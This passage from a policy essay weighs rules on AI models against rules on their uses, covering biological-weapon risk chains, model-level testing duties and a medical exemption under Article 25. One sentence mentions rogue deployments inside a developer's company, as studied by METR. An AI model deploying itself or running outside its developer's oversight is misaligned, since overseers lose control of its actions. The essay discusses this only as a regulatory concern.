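They accept rules for the technology itself as a last resort, when rules about uses are demonstrably impractical, when the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Catastrophic misuse could qualify because punishing someone afterwards would be too late. Another candidate they give is filters that stop image generators from making sexual images of real people, and the EU's new ban has much the same effect.

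Some argue that regulators shouldn't concentrate only on the model, even for biological weapons. An attacker has to turn an idea into genetic data, the data into a living organism, and the organism into something they can grow, test and release. Controls on materials and laboratories still obstruct the later steps even if a chat model explains the earlier ones. Regulators should therefore ask whether AI lets an attacker skip a step or use materials that nobody controls.

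That is a good reason to keep the other controls, but there is still a case for duties attached to the model. A rule about uses has little effect on someone who steals a model or downloads it in another country. It may also come too late to prevent harm inside the developer's own company, such as the rogue deployments that METR studied, because the model may not yet be part of any product. Some testing also makes sense to do only once, because a thousand hospitals can't each fine-tune a leading model to find out whether it could help make a nerve agent, and most would have no access to the version without safeguards.

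The developer, for its part, can't test the model on every hospital's patients. Each needs information that the other has, so the exemption in Article 25 is hard to defend on safety grounds. But without the exemption, a developer that didn't want the extra work might try to block all medical uses, including ones where the model would have helped.
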